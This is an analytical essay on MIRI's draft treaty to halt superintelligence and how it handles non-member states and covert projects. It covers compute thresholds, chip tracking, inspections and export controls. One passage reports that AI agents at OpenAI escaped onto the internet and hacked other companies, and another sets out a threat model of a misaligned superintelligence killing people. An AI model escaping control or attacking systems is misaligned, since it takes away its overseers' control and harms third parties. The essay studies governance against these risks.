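# How MIRI's proposals for an international AI halt deal with rogue states and secret projects

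## What MIRI proposes and why it says a halt must cover every country

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its best-known figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft of the treaty the book calls for, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which no state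 has signed.

Such a halt can fail if a country that never joined continues development, or if a member cheats in secret. Every arms control treaty has both problems, but MIRI thinks they are far worse here because it believes a single ASI would likely cause human extinction.

### The premise: one is enough

*The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) presents MIRI's argument that AI progress does not stop at human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The paper argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

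The step about wrong goals rests on how developers make modern AI. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or set one by hand. Scher and colleagues think a misaligned ASI might then kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival. Yudkowsky adds that engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here would kill everyone, so nobody could try again.

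Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. This supports the claim that developers cannot reliably control what they train. It is much weaker evidence that losing control would lead to everyone's death, and experts disagree widely about whether it would. Scher and colleagues' case for a halt does not depend on the book's near-certainty about extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

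If MIRI is right about ASI, an AI treaty could not tolerate the exceptions that the nuclear treaty has survived. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built the bomb; North Korea signed, left and built one too. The treaty survived all four, and it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. A new nuclear state makes the world more dangerous, but other states can deter it from using its weapons. On MIRI's view, deterrence would not work once someone had built ASI. Scher and colleagues put a single ASI built by a non-signatory on a par with a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI treaty would fail if even one country built ASI, whether or not it had signed.

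Article I of MIRI's proposed agreement asks for more than the NPT's first article, in which nuclear states promise not to help others get the bomb. Members of the AI agreement would promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop ASI development in countries that never joined. The ban would also bind the strongest states, whereas the NPT let them keep their arsenals. For that reason, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) prefers the analogy of a wartime alliance between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany.

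A government that fully believed the premise would have no reason to cheat, since its own ASI would kill its own people. The dangerous violators are therefore the ones that doubt it. *The Coalition* accepts this and imagines a world in which one of the two superpowers is fairly confident of the danger, the other has enough doubt to give it pause, and some powerful actors want the wealth and power of ASI whatever the risk. MIRI concludes that the coalition cannot rely on deterring such actors and has to make it impossible for them to succeed.

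### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

The programme first reached a mass audience on 29 March 2023, when TIME published Yudkowsky (2023), *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs and the shutdown of the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Governments would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. They would track every GPU sold. There would be no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky considered one exemption, for narrow AI trained only on biology, but was ready to drop it if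 it complicated the policy. If the policy began in the United States, China would have to see that America was not seeking an advantage. At the extreme, governments would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The article gave no numbers and named no body to run any of this. In May 2025, MIRI's governance team published a more specific research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It favoured building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery to restrict dangerous AI internationally, leading to a coordinated halt. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* followed online in September 2025, alongside the book. Its drafters say in the opening lines that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

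The November 2025 agreement keeps the September draft's structure and all its numerical limits but changes who is in charge. Two later versions change almost nothing. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats the limits and the governing arrangements. The conference version, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in July 2026 under the original title, also mentions the late 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. It omits the treaty text, which is in the original paper's appendices.

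### The limits

The agreement defines ASI as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for this ability or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the agreement limits something that can be counted.

The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, measures the size of a training run. H100-equivalents measure how fast hardware can perform those operations. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, which performs 990 trillion operations per second at the precision used in the proposal.

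The agreement bans training runs above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold need approval and monitoring. Further training of existing models is banned above a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public. The agreement presumes that developers who exceed the limits without authorisation are trying to build ASI, and it does not accept harmless intentions as a defence.

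The hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger set of chips counts as a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many, far more than a hobbyist does. According to a note in the September draft, the limit is twice the number the book gives as clearly safe but is likely to stay safe for some time.

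The limits fit together, as a little arithmetic shows. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
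| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

Real training wastes some of a chip's capacity, so actual times would be longer, perhaps double. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster would need years to train a forbidden model from scratch, but could violate the ban on further training within months.

For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Strict Threshold is a little below what developers had already done without disaster. Scher and colleagues chose it partly to leave room for better algorithms, but by the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, and would fall below the level at which training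 requires permission. This is why the agreement also restricts research into better training methods, and why its technical staff can propose lower limits. By MIRI's own reasoning, the same limits were also looser when it repeated them in mid-2026 than they had been in 2025.

### Who decides

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency, modeled on the agencies that police nuclear and chemical weapons. All members meet in a conference, where each has one vote. A 15-member Executive Council does most of the governing. Five of its seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto, and ten go to states elected by region. The council decides most questions by simple majority, including whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice.

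In the November agreement, the Executive Council consists of the United States and China, though it can expand. Every proactive decision needs consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates monitoring. A training run above the Monitored Threshold needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Under the September draft, a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within thirty days, unless it had asked for more time.

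Scher and colleagues give the council two members, the United States and China, because these countries lead in AI, no agreement can work without them, and both will have an outsized say whatever its terms. A council of two can also change the rules faster. Because neither government will take the other's word, the agreement lets each check compliance with its own intelligence services and creates as little central authority as possible. According to the November text, other powerful states might join the council later. By May 2026, MIRI was describing the council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

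This design is more realistic about what Washington and Beijing might sign than the September one, under which a majority of other states could have ordered inspectors into either country. But Article III gives the council the power to approve short-notice inspections, so on its face either superpower can block an inspection of itself. Deadlock also leaves existing limits in force. The head of the technical body can tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. If secret or tolerated research keeps improving algorithms, a fixed threshold becomes more permissive every year.

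### What a partial halt would buy

Besides the premise about ASI, MIRI's case for global coverage rests on an estimate of how soon others would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would likely take a couple of years to catch up.

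Those figures are now a year old. In December 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest public American ones, so the six-month estimate is still roughly the right order of magnitude. Comparing public models somewhat understates the American position, because the leading laboratories have stronger systems that they have not released. The two-year figure is less certain, because it depends on who comes third and how much they can build on existing models. A third country could start from the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, which are Chinese.

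Both estimates cover only the time a follower would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further away ASI would be. A follower who has been copying the leader may also slow down once there is nothing new to copy. Even with a short lead, a one-sided pause could still be useful. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a conditional version in which a company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. That could be a reasonable way to begin a halt, but it could not sustain one for the decades MIRI thinks may be necessary.

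In a later post on countries outside the agreement, however, MIRI's governance team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make a halt effective even if some governments did not sign. The halt would still have to cover every country, including those that did not consent to it.

Scher and colleagues name two actors who could break the halt: countries outside the agreement, and covert state-backed ASI projects in countries inside it. They designed the monitoring, the enforcement clauses and the ban on supplying chips to outsiders to counter both, but concede that it is hard to predict how well these measures would work. Covert projects are especially dangerous to an agreement built around two powers, because suspicion alone can damage it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.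 They foresee that leaders might one day weigh the risk that a hidden project builds ASI against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves.

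## Finding secret projects inside member countries

The agreement addresses hidden chips by requiring every government to gather its AI hardware where the others can monitor it. Article V gives each party 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit on its territory, move it to a declared facility, and file a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Parties must then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction, because someone might repair them.

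Large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues think this is currently the only feasible option short of destroying the chips. Security features inside the chips could make remote monitoring possible, but they expect good versions to take another two to five years to develop, plus time to install.

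### What inspectors could find

How hard a cluster is to find depends mostly on its size. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments with their timetable for registering clusters. The training times assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is half its top speed in the low-precision arithmetic they expect developers to use.

| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline | Methods most useful to foreign inspectors |
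|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power monitoring, sales records, site visits |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same, plus black-market intelligence |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 11.7 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, black-market intelligence |
| 100 | Hard below this size | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, site visits, black-market intelligence |
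| 16 | Hard | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market intelligence |

Scher and colleagues also rate compulsory reporting and whistleblowers as very useful at all five sizes.

One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need the electricity supply of a city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines, the substations and the waste heat. Below about 10,000 chips, these signs are harder to detect, so investigators have to rely on comparing the register with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, and on interviewing the technicians who build and cool data centres. Governments can also buy chips from their owners, offer cheap electricity to those who hand them over for monitoring, and run sting operations against illegal dealers.

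Many of the tools for finding small clusters are police powers held by the host government. They would work well against a company or criminal group hiding chips from an honest government. If the government itself is hiding the chips, foreign inspectors have to do without stings and most interviews, and rely on informants, their own intelligence and samples of sales records.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of MIRI's book, considers a state that hides a data centre inside a mountain and powers it with diesel generators. It estimates that 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need twenty. The arithmetic is sound, since 10,000 H100s use 168 megawatt-hours a day. A generator that produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre would burn 42,000 litres to supply that, about what a large tank truck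 holds.

How likely fuel deliveries are to expose a secret training run depends on how long the run lasts. The largest runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On 10,000 chips, such a run would last more than a year and a half and use nearly 600 truckloads of fuel, which other countries' intelligence services could hardly miss. A run that only just crossed the Strict Threshold would take a little more than a day on the same chips. The fuel estimate is therefore a good argument that nobody could secretly match today's largest training runs, but it gives little reason to think inspectors would catch every violation of the agreement's much lower limit.

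The registration deadlines roughly follow the time each cluster would need to break the Strict Threshold. If someone started a forbidden run on 1,000 chips on the day the agreement took effect, the authorities should reach the cluster on day 10, shortly before the run finished. The largest clusters could finish within hours, so officials would go to those sites on the first day. (Article V itself requires parties to consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, which doesn't fit with giving the smallest ones two years.)

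The deadlines work much less well for the ban on further training of existing models, because its limit of 10^23 FLOP is ten times lower. A hundred chips would pass that limit in 12 days, nearly three months before their deadline. Sixteen chips would pass it in about ten weeks, when the authorities might still have more than a year and a half to find them. Further training is also the quicker way to get a better model for someone who already has the weights of a capable one.

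All these dates assume that the authorities know roughly which chips exist. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to reach the Strict Threshold in under two weeks. American authorities lost track of these chips, but Beijing might still be able to find them, since Chinese police can search Chinese buildings. Convincing Washington that it had found them all would be harder. If China declared 200,000 smuggled chips, American officials working from that estimate could not tell whether the declaration was complete or left out up to 800,000.

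Inspectors also have to check what the declared chips are doing, because the agreement lets people keep using existing AI models. Article VII allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. Another method is to allow only slow connections between small groups of chips. This would make large training runs very inefficient, because they require large groups of chips to exchange updates constantly. Ordinary use would still be possible, since running a finished model takes far less communication between groups.

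In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said this research was at an early stage and asked whether bandwidth limits would still work if people got better at training across scattered chips. As a sensible fallback, the agreement requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing.

### When the suspect is a government

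Yudkowsky's TIME article allowed no exceptions for militaries. The November agreement applies the same training limits to them but may check them less closely. Under Article VII, facilities that matter to national security might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues say that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and that lighter checks would make the agreement easier to accept. But a military site is also a likely place for a secret state project, and they concede that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see inside one, so inspectors might visit less often where spying is also difficult.

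The agreement's strongest tool for investigating a suspicious site is the challenge inspection. If a party presents credible information and the Executive Council approves a visit, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face at most 20 of these inspections a year and must approve the inspectors.

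The United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, because the council decides by consensus and nothing in Article X tells a member to abstain when the site is in its own country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI took the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the inspected state has no vote. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* required only a majority vote. Requiring the inspected country to abstain would remove its veto, but it would also let either superpower order an inspection of the other by itself, and both might refuse to sign on those terms.

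Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two governments spying on each other. Under Article X, the Coalition Technical Body must give both of them everything it collects, unfiltered. All parties promise not to interfere with other countries' satellites and other remote sensing, and not to hide prohibited work from them. This is a reasonable substitute for inspections of large data centres, which satellites can see, but a poor one for a site with 1,000 chips, where somebody usually has to go inside to check. Blocking an inspection would be some evidence of a secret project, but an innocent government might also block one to protect military secrets.

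Even a carefully divided secret project needs many staff, and some of them may report it because they fear ASI. Article X bans retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting violations, and sets up confidential reporting channels. Parties must also offer them asylum and safe travel documents. The nuclear treaty has no comparable protection for informants.

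A government running a secret ASI project would already be breaking the agreement, so informants would have little reason to trust its promise not to punish them. Asylum offers better protection, but only to those who can leave the country. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but noted that governments might see this as bribing citizens to betray their country. Whistleblowers could make a secret project much riskier for the state behind it, but other governments can't count on one coming forward, and a lack of tips doesn't show that there is no secret project.

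### Why the agreement also restricts research

Even perfect control of large clusters would not be enough if small ones became able to train dangerous AI. In a forum discussion of the agreement, a critic of the 16-chip limit calculated that 16 H100s would need about 1,981 years to match the largest training runs of the time. The critic thought the limit a bit too low and suggested around 64 chips, a figure that allowed for a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

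At the threefold yearly fall in Scher and colleagues' estimate, a tenfold improvement would take only about two years. If that rate continued, the 1,981 years would shrink quickly:

| Years of continued progress | Reduction in FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1,981 years |
| 5 | 243-fold | About 8 years |
| 10 | About 59,000-fold | About 12 days |

One of the agreement's drafters replied that the calculation should assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic, which would halve all these times. The threefold rate is also an average from years in which thousands of researchers published freely and tested ideas on enormous clusters. Progress would probably be slower under a halt, even an imperfectly enforced one, but it can come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold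 by itself.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities and the design of better AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal and the rest would need monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The September draft restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, but the November version covers such research only if it would bring ASI materially closer or undermine verification.

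Article IX has each government create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The September draft would also have allowed them to monitor researchers' whereabouts. Inspectors would read the code of every training run that needs approval, and an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research, though this catches only people who apply for approval.

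The plan depends on only a small number of people being essential to advanced AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could plausibly track that many people, and could pay some of them to work on something else, as the United States and its partners did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice large research efforts, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

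Most people obey the law, and a ban would deprive the rest of funding, colleagues and published results, which should slow research a great deal. But over a halt meant to last decades, slower research may only delay the point at which small clusters become dangerous.

### When AI does the research

The November agreement assumes that existing AI models cannot do much AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of ASI. The agreement therefore focuses on stopping new training and allows existing models to stay in use.

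OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) weakens that assumption. It measures how much the company's research gains from coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out technical tasks by themselves. In October 2026, agents independently completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

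Existing models are already useful for AI research, but the figures don't show that agents could carry on a research programme without people, and OpenAI still describes humans as central. Finishing half of the short tasks also doesn't double the speed of research, because people still have to choose the questions and fix the failures. OpenAI's agents can also run experiments on its huge clusters, which a covert project would lack.

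A second piece of evidence is the speed of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

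If better algorithms caused this, the threefold yearly estimate may now be too low, and the agreement's limits would go out of date sooner. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, 16 chips would reach the 12-day mark in the table in less than five years instead of ten. But the chart plots loss against the models' release dates, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs, which the agreement would stop. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers the simple explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once.

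There are other reasons not to read too much into the curve. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, reports that two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break. METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The METR analysis is a reason to recheck the threefold estimate, but it is weak evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development.

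OpenAI's figures are the more serious problem for the November design. Article VIII would ban forbidden research whether people or AI agents did it, but inspectors would struggle to enforce this. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. The slow connections that hinder training would not hinder agents, which only need to run existing models. Tracking a few thousand experts also achieves less if a small team can hand much of its work to software. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which would require more invasive measures.

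## Countries that refuse to join or later leave

Registers, inspections and research bans bind only the countries that accept them. A common objection to the agreement is that a partial halt would hold back cautious countries while reckless ones overtook them. MIRI replied in November 2025 with the post *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*

According to MIRI, a country outside the agreement could do serious damage even without building ASI. Companies in member countries might move forbidden research to laboratories there, and researchers might follow the jobs. Firms that don't pay for monitoring could undercut those that do, and the firms losing business would lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement. Outside laboratories could also keep improving chips and algorithms, so that dangerous training would need less hardware everywhere.

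An outsider's project could also break up the coalition. If members with their own chips learned that an outsider was racing to build ASI and weren't sure they could stop it, they might leave the agreement and race too. The coalition therefore has to keep outsiders far enough behind that the United States and China both feel safe continuing the halt.

### Keeping chips away from outsiders

MIRI's main answer is that a country without AI chips can do little harm. Under Article VI, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips need), through testing, packaging and assembly, until it is installed in a declared facility. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

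The rules for trade depend on the product and the buyer:

| Product | Sale to a member | Sale to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

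Chipmaking machines get stricter treatment than AI chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves.

The last row of the table is broad because the agreement counts any chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which manufacturers reached around 2011. Taken literally, that includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. The coalition could put enormous pressure on a holdout this way, but it would also threaten the ordinary electronics trade of countries with no interest in ASI.

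Denying AI hardware to countries outside the coalition looks feasible because few companies can make the necessary parts. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used for most AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that etch the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate high-bandwidth memory. MIRI concludes that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

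China is the main exception to this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it has its own emerging supply chain, a caveat missing from the notes to the September draft on the If Anyone Builds It website. In late 2025 MIRI described China's progress as slow, and trade in 2026 partly supports that view. According to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University, Washington approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each of the H200, NVIDIA's successor to the H100. This suggests that Chinese factories still couldn't meet domestic demand, though it doesn't show how quickly they are improving. If China were a founding member, its factories would be inspected like everyone else's, but if it stayed out or left, it could make chips for itself and other outsiders.

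Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, because inspectors would monitor how those chips were used. Scher and colleagues mention two stricter options: banning outsiders from renting chips, and banning them from using members' AI models online.

MIRI correctly expects the stocks of chips that outsiders already own to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but better algorithms could easily make up for the loss. A country that lost a fifth of its chips every year would need only a 25% yearly gain in training efficiency to compensate, and the recent average is a threefold gain. An isolated country would probably progress more slowly than that, and MIRI thinks it would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage in hardware. But copying is easier than inventing, and a later MIRI post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually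 be 60× per Year* (2025), suggests that the cost of matching an existing capability may fall much faster than the threefold figure implies. Waiting for old chips to wear out is therefore a weak defence against a country that already has tens of thousands of them.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have trouble signing a treaty alongside China, which claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose following the way Taiwan is treated under nuclear agreements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

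Inspections could work the same way for chips, but trade would be harder to arrange. If the coalition treated Taiwan as an outsider, Article VI would create a presumption against selling it the machines its factories depend on. If the coalition treated Taiwan as a member, each sale would need the council's consent, and China could veto it. Taiwan would need a special exemption, which the draft doesn't contain.

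### Rewards, penalties and researchers who move abroad

The coalition would rather turn outsiders into members than police them indefinitely. Members could own AI chips and run existing models under supervision. MIRI also suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and giving poorer countries technical help. Monitoring is expensive, especially for a small state without much of an intelligence service, so the founders would do most of it in the early years. The council's members would fund the coalition's entire regular budget.

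Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and limits on raw materials for their AI industries, followed if necessary by sanctions and visa bans. MIRI considers it vital to bring in every country with a very large stock of advanced chips. It expects most of them to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

Researchers are harder to control than chips. Article VIII forbids members to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research. MIRI's post extends this duty to members' "persons" anywhere in the world, and says people who move abroad to do such research should know that they risk arrest. But Article VIII binds only governments, and requires each to stop banned research within its own jurisdiction. To reach a citizen working in a non-member country, members would have to pass laws that apply abroad.

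Some laws already restrict the technical help that citizens can give to other countries. Since October 2022, for example, American citizens have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity under the statute of the International Criminal Court, though neither the United States nor China belongs to that court. Paying former AI developers to do other work would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Even a skilled team could not train a large model without chips, so researchers who emigrate are most dangerous in countries that already have a large stockpile of chips.

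### Leaving the agreement

Article XV lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from older arms treaties. The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a custodian approved by the council, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say these demands go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

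They had North Korea in mind. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and they concede that the sanctions that followed did not stop its nuclear program. The legal response was also weak. As Ford recounts in the *Fletcher Forum*, an international affairs journal, the UN Security Council only encouraged suppliers in 2009 to recover nuclear items from countries that leave the treaty. Members never clearly agreed on whether North Korea had left. At conferences, officials kept its nameplate behind the chair's desk to avoid displaying it or throwing it away.

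Article XV would settle the legal questions by setting out what a departing country owed and establishing that it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. It would do much less to stop a government determined to build ASI, which would more likely expel the inspectors and start training than spend a year dismantling its data centres under foreign supervision. The coalition would at least know where the declared chips were, and most countries couldn't replace them, whereas North Korea could make its own plutonium for nuclear weapons.

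The rule would be hardest to apply to the two countries that matter most. If the United States withdrew, it would have to give up or destroy an enormous part of its technology industry, but nobody could make it comply. Until it left, it could also veto any proposed custodian. In a forum discussion of the agreement, a supporter of a less restrictive plan reported running several wargames in which such regimes often broke down.

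Scher and colleagues describe stronger safeguards they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner quit. Between two superpowers, kill switches would be far more useful than a notice period, because they don't need the cooperation of the country that is leaving. But they would also let either government cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis, so both might refuse them.

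### Would other countries follow the United States and China?

The plan assumes that a coalition led by the two superpowers could attract nearly every other state. Nuclear arms control offers mixed evidence for this. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most countries joined, but France and China did so only in 1992, and three nuclear states still haven't signed. Great powers also make exceptions for countries that are useful to them. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade. A coalition might be tempted to make a similar exception for an important ally that refused to stop AI development.

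Denying equipment to a country that refused to join an AI halt would be much easier than denying nuclear equipment to India. India could build reactors itself, but no country can currently make leading AI chips without foreign suppliers.

Middle powers would also have good reason to dislike the terms. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the agreement for everyone by consensus, while other members can only send it recommendations. A country such as France or India would be accepting rules that the United States and China could rewrite without its consent, and it could leave only by surrendering its chip clusters. Scher and colleagues recognise that powerful states will join only if joining serves their interests. Offering seats on the council would make joining more attractive, but each new council member would gain a veto.

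Critics also doubt that the two founders, the United States and China, would sign. One participant in the forum discussion asked why Washington wouldn't simply accuse Beijing of trying to slow America down. Another critic, writing about a similar treaty, argued that China would lose less by breaking its promises as it became able to make its own chips.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) answers doubts about Beijing with official statements. President Xi Jinping called in 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. At the 2025 World Economic Forum, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. These statements make it harder to claim that China won't negotiate about AI risk, but they fall well short of an offer to stop training.

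American statements have been less encouraging. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios telling the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI. MIRI's two-member council might suit the United States better than a UN agency, but China wants the UN to play the central role.

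MIRI's broader reply is an analogy with wartime alliances between rivals. *The Coalition* lists seven, including the one between Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. MIRI acknowledges that the threat from ASI is less clear than that from an invading army, but expects it to become clearer. The examples show that rivals can form an alliance despite deep mistrust. But the longest of the seven lasted ten years, and a halt may have to last for decades.

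### The staged path and the diplomacy of 2026

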